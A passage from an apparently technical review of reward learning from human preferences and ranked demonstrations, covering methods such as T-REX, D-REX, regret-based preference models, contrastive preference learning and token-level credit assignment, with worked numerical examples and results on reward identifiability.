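Time and distance are easy to obtain as labels, but neither distinguishes a clumsy finished attempt from a skilful one. A person can often see the difference at once, even in a task they could not perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies from such judgments, without demonstrations.

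A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward network's score for a clip is the sum of its rewards over all the steps, so

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ r(clip 1) − Σ r(clip 2)).

A tie counts as half a win for each clip. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the current reward and produces new clips to compare. People may not judge clips by their summed reward, and regret-based preference models assume instead that they judge how good the choices in each clip were.

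Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. If someone presses the wrong button when the better clip scores 10 higher, the ordinary loss is 10, so a few slips could distort the whole reward. Under the random-answer assumption, the loss can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. To keep the scores from growing too large, they adjusted a penalty on large weights until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

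Christiano et al. (2017) averaged several reward networks, each trained on a different sample of human comparisons between pairs of short clips of behavior. They then asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested, with people judging less than 1 per cent of the policy's behaviour. On some tasks, human judgments worked better than the true reward, perhaps because they gave more guidance along the way. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. Comparing new clips throughout training also prevented the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward, because people saw the resulting behaviour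 and could rank it lower.

### Ranked demonstrations

Asking a person for comparisons throughout training takes a lot of their time. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which needs all its rankings at the start. Its inputs are demonstrations ordered from worst to best, without the demonstrator's actions. The loss is the same as for comparisons of clips, and training the reward function needs no simulator or planning.

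Learning from rankings rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because any reward that ranks the demonstrations correctly has a lower loss.

Rankings can also help a policy outperform the best demonstration. If three demonstrations show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, ranked from slowest to fastest, copying the best one gives a robot that runs at 3 metres per second. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking, and a policy trained on it makes the robot run as fast as it can. But a reward that peaks at 3 metres per second and then declines fits the ranking equally well. Which one the network learns depends on how it generalises, so whether T-REX outperforms the demonstrator has to be tested by experiment.

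A dozen demonstrations provide only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into short pieces and gave each piece the rank of the demonstration it came from. For most Atari games they trained on 6,000 pairs of pieces. Some labels are wrong, since a bad game can contain a good stretch. They also required the piece from the better game to start no earlier than the piece from the worse one. This rule worked better than pairing pieces at random, but it encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on, so the pieces are partly ranked by time.

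The demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing agents, and the reward network's input excluded the score and the number of lives left. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

T-REX sometimes achieved a high score without recovering the true reward. In Q\*bert, its policy scored 32,346 points, compared with the demonstrator's 800, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, but the learned reward predicted the true scores of other Q\*bert games poorly. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss, yet the policy still did slightly better than the best demonstration.

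T-REX tolerates some errors in the rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, performance fell little until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority judgments agreed with the true scores on only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. If the demonstrator is learning, the order in which it produced the demonstrations can replace a human ranking. On the simulated-robot tasks, this order gave results mostly comparable to those from the correct ranking.

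### Rankings made by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that needs no human rankings. D-REX first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations, then runs it at several noise levels, where a level of 0.25 means that a quarter of the actions are random. It ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, and T-REX learns a reward from these rankings.

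The reward should penalise crashes if they become more common as the noise increases, but it can ignore the colour of the sky if that is the same at every noise level. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 100 ranked trajectories from ten demonstrations, using five noise levels between 0.02 and 1. The main assumption is that more noise makes performance worse, and in the nine tasks where they checked this, average performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

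D-REX did better than the best demonstration in all nine tasks except Pong. The improvement was 77 per cent for a simulated hopping robot and 418 per cent for a running one. These figures come from the best of three training runs. The hopping robot's results varied widely between trials, and GAIL did better on that task. In many games, staying alive is enough to earn points, so a reward that only counted time might have worked as well. However, a policy trained on a reward of 1 for every step did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

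Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learned policy is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. Let the learned reward be w·φ(s), with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1, and let it differ from the true reward by at most e in any state. Let d be the largest difference, over all features, between the discounted totals of the learned policy and those of the truly best policy. The learned policy beats the demonstrator if

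best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side limits how far the learned policy's return can fall below the best possible return. The difference in feature totals contributes at most d, because the weights are bounded. Errors in the reward contribute at most 2e/(1 − γ), the same limit as for a reward with missing features. The learned policy therefore does better than any demonstrator whose return is below the best possible by more than the sum of these two terms. With γ = 0.9, e = 0.01 and d = 0.1, that sum is 0.3.

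The condition shows why a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, but nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. Rankings are not part of the condition, and they help only if they make e smaller. A method can also beat the demonstrator when the condition fails, because the two sources of loss rarely reach their limits at the same time.

Noise is a good substitute for human rankings only where it reliably makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that noise may not do so in more complex tasks. D-REX also produces only one kind of bad behaviour, the kind caused by random actions. If a demonstrator deliberately searches the wrong area, comparing that search with a noisier version doesn't show that the search was unproductive.

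### The ranking game

T-REX and D-REX fit a reward once and keep it fixed, while GAIL keeps updating its classifier but can't use rankings among imperfect attempts. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches. Training alternates between fitting a reward network to a set of rankings and training a policy to maximise that reward. The set always ranks the expert above the current policy, and can also include rankings among older recordings.

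The loss is not the logistic one. For each ranking, it trains the reward to be 0 in states from the worse behaviour and k in states from the better one, using squared error:

average of R² over the worse behaviour + average of (R − k)² over the better behaviour.

The scores can't run off to infinity, because the designer has fixed the gap. Where the only ranking is expert above policy, the best answer in a given state is

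R = k × (expert visits) / (expert visits + policy visits).

With k = 1, the reward is exactly the output of GAIL's best discriminator, so once the agent and expert behave alike, it again contains no information about the task. This fits a limitation reported by Sikchi and colleagues, that their method learns good policies but not robust, reusable rewards.

They prove a bound on the gap between the learner's and the expert's returns. The bound shrinks as the reward network and the policy get closer to their best fits and as k increases, but in practice it is loose. For example, if γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10. With k equal to 1, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and an error term of just 0.0001 for the reward network, the bound still allows a gap of 8.

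The experiments are better evidence that the method works. Given one expert trajectory without actions, two versions of the method reached 97 and 94 per cent of the expert's performance on a simulated humanoid, compared with 78 per cent for the best earlier method. On a simpler walking robot, that earlier method did slightly better than both. Both versions also used artificial trajectories, which blend the policy's states with the expert's and have target rewards between 0 and k. The blending gives the policy a smoother reward to maximise.

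The rankings among imperfect attempts mattered most on two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand. Earlier methods that learned from states alone failed on both, even with more expert data. The ranking game solved both tasks with the help of ten older trajectories ranked by their true reward. T-REX did not reach near-expert performance from preferences, so the improvement appears to come from combining preferences with an expert demonstration. However, a real user would not have the true reward used to rank the trajectories.

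### Where rankings come from now

Much of the work since then has aimed to make comparisons easier to collect or more informative. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which language models, or models that also take images as input, judge an agent's behaviour in place of a person. Robometer produces comparisons without any judge by playing videos backwards and pairing videos with mismatched instructions.

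*Imitating the Imperfect* uses a mixed collection of demonstrations to infer how skilled each demonstrator was, so it needs neither expert rankings nor added noise. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training a policy on a fixed reward, because the policy can move into states that the demonstrations never covered. Rank2Reward's classifier discourages the policy from entering such states, and the 2017 clip-comparison method corrects for the problem by asking people about the new behaviour. Both methods have to keep doing this while the policy trains.

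The largest use of the logistic model is now in language models, where it compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward network takes the prompt and an answer as input, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Fang and colleagues point out that scoring each answer with a single number always puts the answers in a consistent order from best to worst, but preferences may not have such an order. Suppose equal numbers of users rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best logistic fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

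One way round this is to estimate a probability for every pair directly, but 100 items then need 4,950 probabilities instead of 99 score differences. Another is to give each group of users its own scores and mix the resulting predictions. This can represent the cycle above, but Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse. Researchers are still working out when comparisons are enough to tell the groups apart.

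## How each model divides credit among time steps

Much of the evidence about a demonstration applies to it as a whole, such as whether it ended well or went better than another one. Credit assignment means working out which steps were responsible. A six-step demonstration is enough to show how differently the models do this.

Suppose an operator drives a robot from the entrance (A) through the hallway (B) and into a wrong room (C). The robot then returns to the hallway, waits there for one step and reaches the goal (G), which gives the state sequence A, B, C, B, B, G.

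| Model | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels, averaged | 0 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Temporal ranking | lowest | 0.69 above C | 0.69 below B | highest |
| Maximum entropy, first gradient | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The same, with four more steps at G | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Trajectory ranking, first gradient | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Time labels rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The three hallway steps are labeled 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.53, and the wrong-room step is labeled 0.4. Temporal ranking compares each hallway step with the wrong-room step. The hallway comes later in two of the three comparisons, so without a prior its score is ln 2 (0.69) higher than the wrong room's. The goal comes later than every state it is compared with, and the entrance comes earlier.

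Both methods put the four states in a sensible order, but the order of the hallway and the wrong room depends on the wait. If the robot had gone straight from the hallway to the goal on its return, the hallway's labels would be 0.25 and 0.75, and the wrong room's would be 0.5. Both states would then average 0.5, and the ranking would be tied at one win each.

The maximum-entropy gradient is observed visits minus expected visits. If the learner starts with a policy that visits the four states equally often, the expected count over six steps is 1.5 visits to each. The recording has three visits to the hallway and one to each of the other states, so the first update raises the hallway's reward and lowers the goal's. This is the bias towards frequent states that Burke and colleagues criticise, though later updates can correct it.

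If the operator leaves the robot at the goal for four more steps, the expected count becomes 2.5 and the goal gets the largest increase, even though the task is the same. But the extra steps lower the goal's average time label from 1 to 0.78.

Abbeel and Ng's feature-linear method starts in the same direction. With one feature per state and the same starting policy, its first weights are 0.87 for the hallway and −0.29 for each of the other three states. With discounting, the goal gets the lowest weight of the four, because a visit five steps in counts for only 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

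Trajectory ranking needs a second recording. Suppose a person ranks the direct route A, B, G above the first one. The difference between the two returns, without discounting, is

[r(A) + r(B) + r(G)] − [r(A) + 3r(B) + r(C) + r(G)] = −2r(B) − r(C).

Training therefore lowers 2r(B) + r(C). The goal's reward cancels because both routes visit the goal once, so this comparison gives no information about that reward.

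### Scores that behave like values

Time labels and temporal rankings order states much as a value function does. If the only reward is 1 for entering the goal and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the hallway, one step from the goal, has a value of 1. The entrance and the wrong room, each two steps away, have values of 0.9, although being in any of these three places earns no reward. Yang and colleagues call the progress score in Rank2Reward "a value function-like measure", but they still use its logarithm as the reward at each step.

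A robot that receives each state's score as a reward at every step can learn to wait instead of reaching the goal. Suppose a state next to the goal scores 0.8 and the robot can stay there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, while entering a goal that scores 1 and ends the episode is worth 1. Staying forever in any state that scores more than 0.1 is worth more than entering the goal.

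One remedy is to keep paying after the robot arrives. If the episode continues and the goal pays 1 per step, reaching it is worth 10, which beats 8. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, set up their tasks this way, with the robot staying at the goal until a fixed time limit. They use time-based labels directly as rewards, but the labels rise along a curve:

w(t) = 1 − [1 − (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1)]^t.

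t is the step, T is the last step and α controls how sharply the curve rises. With α = 1, the six steps get about 0, 0.01, 0.08, 0.34, 0.84 and 1. The hallway's average falls from 0.53 with equal increments to 0.40, and the wrong room's falls from 0.40 to 0.08. Li and colleagues derive the curve from the probability that the robot has already reached a goal state, but they chose its exponential part because it suited their environments.

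Each state in a failed attempt gets the label −w(t), so the last states before a failure get the largest penalties. This makes sense if a robot has knocked an object off the table and can't get it back, since it can't succeed from any later state. The mistake itself gets a smaller penalty, but a planner can still learn to avoid it because of the penalties that follow.

TW-CRL had the highest average return on seven of eight simulated tasks and essentially tied with maximum-entropy IRL on the eighth. In the harder of two mazes with traps, it scored 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, 78 for maximum-entropy IRL and 49 for AIRL. Unlike TW-CRL, those three methods learn only from successful demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the time labels.

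Rank2Reward uses a different method to avoid rewarding the robot for waiting. Its reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so a state with a progress probability of 0.8 gives a reward of −0.22 per step, or a discounted total of −2.2 if the robot stays there forever. The robot may therefore learn to escape these penalties by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. Episodes of fixed length remove this incentive.

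### Paying for changes in the score

Another option, potential shaping, is to reward the change in the score, γ × score(next) − score(now). With γ = 0.9, waiting forever in a state that scores 0.8 gives a reward of −0.08 per step, for a discounted total of −0.8. Moving from that state to a goal that scores 1 gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1.

The usual definition of shaping sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends. Entering the goal then lowers the robot's total reward by 0.8, the same as waiting forever, so the changes alone give the robot no reason to finish, and it needs a separate reward for doing so. If the goal keeps its score of 1, the robot receives an extra 0.9 for entering it, which makes finishing better than waiting. But letting every final state keep its score also rewards failures. A robot that drops a cup and ends the attempt in a state the network scores at 0.7 receives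 an extra 0.63.

Rewarding changes also divides credit differently within the recording. With the averaged time labels and no discounting, the five moves receive +0.53, −0.13, +0.13, 0 and +0.47. The second and third moves, into the wrong room and back, cancel out, and the fourth, a wait, receives nothing.

### One label for a whole sum

A ranking of whole trajectories constrains only sums of rewards. Suppose fitting the ranking requires 2r(B) + r(C) = −3, where B is the hallway and C is the wrong room. A reward of −1 in both states satisfies this, and could represent a time penalty on every step. So does −1.5 for the hallway and 0 for the wrong room, or 0 for the hallway and −3 for the wrong room. All three fit the comparison equally well, but they divide the penalty differently between the two states.

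If the learner stores a separate reward for each state and starts from zero, gradient descent lowers the hallway's reward twice as fast as the wrong room's, because the longer route visits the hallway two extra times and the wrong room only once. The rewards reach −1.2 for the hallway and −0.6 for the wrong room. This difference comes from how often each state appears, and the learner has no evidence about which one caused the delay.

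More comparisons can show which steps lower a trajectory's rank. If A, B, B, G is ranked below A, B, G, the hallway (B) must account for the lower rank, since the only difference is an extra step there. Short clips also help because they contain fewer steps that could explain a ranking.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

So far, a person comparing trajectories has been adding up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum over a clip its partial return and argue that people often judge something else. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When moves have certain outcomes,

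regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. A person who judges by regret therefore considers where the clip begins and ends as well as what happens in between.

In the six-step example, suppose that every move, including staying in place, has a reward of −1, and that the hallway connects directly to the other three states. Without discounting, the best possible return is −1 from the hallway and −2 from the entrance or the wrong room. The advantage of a move is the negative of its regret.

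| Move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance to hallway | −1 | 0 |
| Hallway to wrong room | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong room to hallway | −1 | 0 |
| Waiting in the hallway | −1 | −1 |
| Hallway to goal | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | −5 | −3 |

When an agent enters the wrong room and has to go back, reward penalizes each move equally, while regret assigns the full penalty for the detour, including the move back, to the decision to enter that room.

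The direct route has a partial return of −2 and a regret of 0, so it leads by 3 on either measure. Comparing these complete routes therefore can't show which measure people use, but comparing shorter clips can. Moving from the hallway to the goal and moving from the hallway to the wrong room both have a partial return of −1, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people prefer the move to the goal 88 per cent of the time.

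Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is about to hit a brick wall but hasn't yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, it avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, though most people would probably prefer the second.

Partial return and regret also treat luck differently. When outcomes are random, regret compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high partial return, but it can still have high regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

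To test the models, Knox and colleagues hired online workers to compare pairs of clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gave −50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. The workers learned these rules as dollar amounts and practised driving before judging 40 to 50 pairs each. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

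The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving the observed choice a typical probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent, so regret was somewhat better than partial return. In a separate check, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. This supports the idea that people care about where a clip starts and ends.

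The regret model also learned good policies from fewer of these preferences than the partial-return model did. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected some extra pairs to help the partial-return model, and without these pairs that model did worse than a random policy. The results are good evidence for the regret model in a small task whose rules people had just learned, but weaker evidence for it in tasks where people can't tell what the best decision would have been.

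### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most preference-learning systems fit a sum of per-step scores and call those scores rewards. If people judge by regret, the fitted scores approximate advantages, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. In the example, the learner would recover the advantages in the right-hand column of the table and treat them as the rewards in the left-hand column.

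Treating advantages as rewards does little harm if the advantages are exact. The best move in every state scores 0 and every other move scores less, so maximising the total produces the right policy. The advantage is also the original reward shaped by the optimal value function, so it gives immediate feedback. In tests on small grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward. Picking the highest-scoring move in each state would have made even that experience unnecessary. Yu and colleagues note that AIRL's discriminator also learns an optimal advantage.

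The scores are a poor description of the task, however. Reaching the goal scores 0, the same as walking down the hallway towards it.

Errors can also change the robot's behaviour. Adding a constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't rule it out. If the learner adds 1.5 to every advantage in the table, waiting in the hallway earns 0.5 per step, and the robot can collect that forever without going to the goal. Subtracting a constant can make the robot end the episode too early.

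Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned scores in 1,080 training runs on small grids. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could explain which use did better by whether the robot could earn a positive total by looping and whether the best policy was to finish the task. They recommend including clips that continue after the task ends, with zero reward for each extra step. This fixes the zero point of the scores. It brought the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the bias completely.

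This gives another way to interpret chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT and Sparrow. Their developers trained a model to score a whole reply, then optimised each reply as if nothing after it mattered. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify in a conversation, because a good question now may lead to a better answer later. If people judge replies by regret, the score includes the reply's effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is reasonable.

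### Learning the policy directly

Fitting a reward under the regret model is awkward because V\* changes whenever the reward does. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by leaving out the reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, an action's advantage is α times the logarithm of its probability. They therefore score a clip by

Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

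and train the policy π so that preferred clips score higher.

Suppose the policy in the hallway moves to the goal with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and moves to the wrong room with probability 0.1. With α = 1, the model predicts that people prefer the move to the goal over the move to the wrong room with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. Each step's credit is the log-probability of its action. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a learner can't add a constant to every action's credit.

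The method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, but with limited data, many policies can have the same loss. For example, a comparison between moving to the goal and moving to the wrong room depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that nearly always waits could fit it too. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by weighting the rejected clip's score slightly less, which favours policies that give high probability to the recorded actions.

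The method beat earlier approaches on five of six simulated robot tasks when it learned from the robot's state. When it learned from images, it was about 1.6 times as fast as the main alternative and used under a quarter of the parameters. A program generated the preferences in these tests using regret, so they fit the method's assumptions.

Its results with human preferences were mixed. It scored 109 on one set of hopping-robot recordings, compared with 89 for the method that first learned a reward. On one set of walking-robot recordings, it scored 48, compared with 72 for the other method. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences fit the regret model poorly because one person had labelled them using a planned set of rules. Later works that start from the regret model include *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

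### Giving some moments more weight

A person may also base a judgement on a few memorable moments. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, model a clip's score as a weighted sum,

Σ wₜ rₜ.

Each reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and each weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, learns both from the preferences alone. In recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

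Kim and colleagues don't use those weights when they train the policy. The policy receives rₜ at each step and maximises the ordinary discounted sum, so a flip that accounted for most of a person's judgement would count as only one step among many. The weights do help the network fit people's preferences, and may improve the rewards it learns.

Policies still did well with these rewards, averaging 49 points on four maze tasks, compared with 20 for an equally weighted reward based on the current state and action and 59 for the true reward. An older network, whose rewards could depend on history but were weighted equally, scored 24. Letting rewards depend on history was therefore not enough to reach 49, but because the type of network also changed, the experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

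People's preferences often disagreed with those generated by a program that added up the true rewards. In one maze example, only the person took account of the direction the robot was heading. This fits Knox and colleagues' case against partial return. It also means success with program-generated preferences may not carry over to preferences from people.

In a harder test, Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons and a reward that depends on history to teach a hopping robot to do double backflips. A reward based only on the current state and action can't depend on how many turns the robot has completed, and a robot trained with one failed to learn the move.

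### Spreading one score over a long response

The same problem arises in training language models, with many more steps. A response consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a reward model usually scores it only once it is complete. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on how to divide this credit. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training gives every token in a response the same credit, positive or negative. This is crude but works for shorter responses. An agent's task can involve more than a hundred turns, and if a wrong tool call on turn three makes the task fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

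*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes a method called RED, which scores a response after each token and credits the token with the change in score. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 as three tokens arrive, they get 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. This is the same idea as rewarding changes in a robot's progress score, and it has a similar weakness, because a reward model trained on finished responses may score unfinished ones inaccurately. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment* instead estimates whether the training update at each token would move the policy toward a higher reward-model score.

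Other methods keep the total fixed and change how much each token gets. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a token's weight is

(1 − β) + β × (its relevance / average relevance).

With β = 0.5 and relevances of 1, 1 and 4, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, which still average 1. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences first and then among their tokens. Neither method uses negative weights, so a bad sentence in a good response still gets some reward. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a separate reward for each reasoning step, so an error in one step doesn't have to lower the reward for the others. Within a step, the tokens with the most influence on the score get the largest share of the reward or penalty.

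*SCAR* (2025) can give negative credit to a phrase that makes a good response worse. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose one phrase scores 2 alone, another scores 1 alone, and together they score 5. The first phrase adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 3. The second gets the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, and the credits add up to the full score. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of phrases, so *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), which includes the same method, discusses ways to approximate the calculation.

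*SCAR* compares this with dividing the score by the reward model's attention weights. In its example, attention gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. SCAR made modest gains on a summarisation task, where an AI judge preferred its summaries to those from the attention method 54.9 per cent of the time, and to those from training with a single final score 56.3 per cent of the time.

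*ARCA* (2026) contrasts such redistribution with methods that learn a separate reward for each token. One of these, Reinforced Token Optimization, takes token rewards from the log-probabilities of a model trained on preferences. Contrastive preference learning treats a robot's actions in a similar way.

Redistribution makes the feedback more detailed, but the details can be wrong. Zhang proves that a record of the text, the actions and the outcomes may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools and always succeeds, but its choice matches a condition that the record leaves out. One tool may always work while the other works only under the condition in which the agent chooses it, and the record would be the same whichever tool always works. Yet switching from the second tool to the first would raise the success rate by half if the first always works,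 and lower it by half if the second does.

To settle the question, a researcher has to restore the situation from just before the choice, try each tool and compare the results. Feeding the same text back into the model isn't enough if a website or file has since changed. Zhang treats credit from reward models and AI judges as a proxy unless someone has checked it against such experiments.

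## How much of a reward the data can determine

More data makes an estimate more precise, but it can't distinguish between rewards that would produce exactly the same data. Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards are indistinguishable for each common kind of data. They assume unlimited samples, a known environment with finitely many states and actions, and people who behave exactly as the model predicts, so no algorithm could narrow down the reward further from the same kind of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that ambiguity and wrong behavioural models will never disappear entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

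Like potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number, redistribution over next states can change a reward without the data showing it. Redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of one action but keeps their average the same. For example, the slippery ramp gave a reward of 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Changing these rewards to 10 and −10, or to −3 and 3, keeps the average at 0. An outcome that never happens doesn't affect the average, so redistribution can give it any reward.

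### What each kind of data leaves open

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Trajectories from an optimal policy | The same, plus almost any change in states the policy never visits |
| Maximum-entropy or Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution |
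| Trajectories from such a policy | Shaping, redistribution, and any change to unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Changes to impossible moves only |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states, and any change to unreachable moves |
| Noiseless ordering of segments | Scaling and changes to impossible moves; in some tasks, any change that keeps rewards in order and zero at zero |
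| Noiseless ordering of whole trajectories | At least scaling, shaping as for noisy comparisons, and changes to unreachable moves |

The result for optimal policies assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, so an action that never appears must be worse. Without this assumption, a reward of zero fits again. With it, a new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

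E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Ψ is the value function of the new reward. We can therefore pick any value for each state, pay the optimal actions just enough to reach it, and pay the other actions any smaller amount. This is why an optimal demonstrator's behaviour fits a mud penalty of 0.5 as well as one of 500.

Recorded trajectories constrain the reward even less, because an optimal policy may never visit some states. A reward of 1,000 could lie just beyond the yard, provided the penalty for entering the yard outweighs it.

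A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, because mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than mistakes that lose little. If the learner knows the demonstrator's reliability β, the action probabilities also determine the scale of the reward.

Noisy comparisons of segments reveal the most, at least in theory. If a person can compare a single move with an empty clip, whose return is 0, the logistic model gives

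R = (1/β) × log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability of preferring the move. If β is 1 and people prefer the move 73 per cent of the time, its reward is 1. In practice, people usually compare clips of equal length, which leaves an added constant undetermined. The result also relies on the noise following the logistic model exactly.

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. Suppose a robot can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble that pays either 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.5 on average. If the top prize were 1.5 instead of 3, the gamble would be worth only 0.75 and the guaranteed reward would be better. A perfect judge would rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the ranking can't show which choice is best. A noisy judge would choose the top prize over the guaranteed reward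 more often when the prize is 3 than when it is 1.5, and this difference reveals the size of the gap.

How tightly a noiseless ordering constrains the reward depends on the task. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 1.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the first action twice then ties with taking the second once, because 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Any reward that preserves this tie must keep the ratio at 1.9, so only the scale is free. In a task where one move gives a positive reward and all later rewards are zero, any positive value for that move fits the ordering.

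Most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons, which matters only when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity within one environment, so a second environment may help more than a second kind of data.

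### Rewards that order all policies alike

Two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank the other policies differently. Suppose the delivery robot can take the corridor, cross the yard or stay at the door forever. With a mud penalty of 0.5, these options return 0.9, 0.4 and 0. With a penalty of 500, the corridor is still best, but staying at the door is now better than crossing the yard. The difference matters if the optimiser fails to find the best policy and produces another one.

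Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a given environment where every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states turns one into the other.

It is easy to see that these three changes preserve the order:

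- Shaping lowered the return of both robot routes by 1, the potential of the door, and would do the same to every other policy.
- Doubling every reward changes 0.9 and 0.4 to 1.8 and 0.8.
- Paying −3 and 3 on the slippery ramp instead of 3 and −3 leaves its expected return at 0.

The less obvious half of the theorem is that no other change to the reward preserves the ordering of policies. Random policies help explain why. When the mud penalty is 0.5, taking the corridor on four trips in nine and staying at the door on the other five returns 0.4 on average, the same as the yard. If the penalty were 0.4, matching the yard would require taking the corridor on five trips in nine. A complete ordering includes policies equivalent to all such mixtures, so it fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between policies as well as their order. Economists recover utilities from choices between lotteries in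 the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also bases its distances between rewards on this theorem.

### Separating present from future reward

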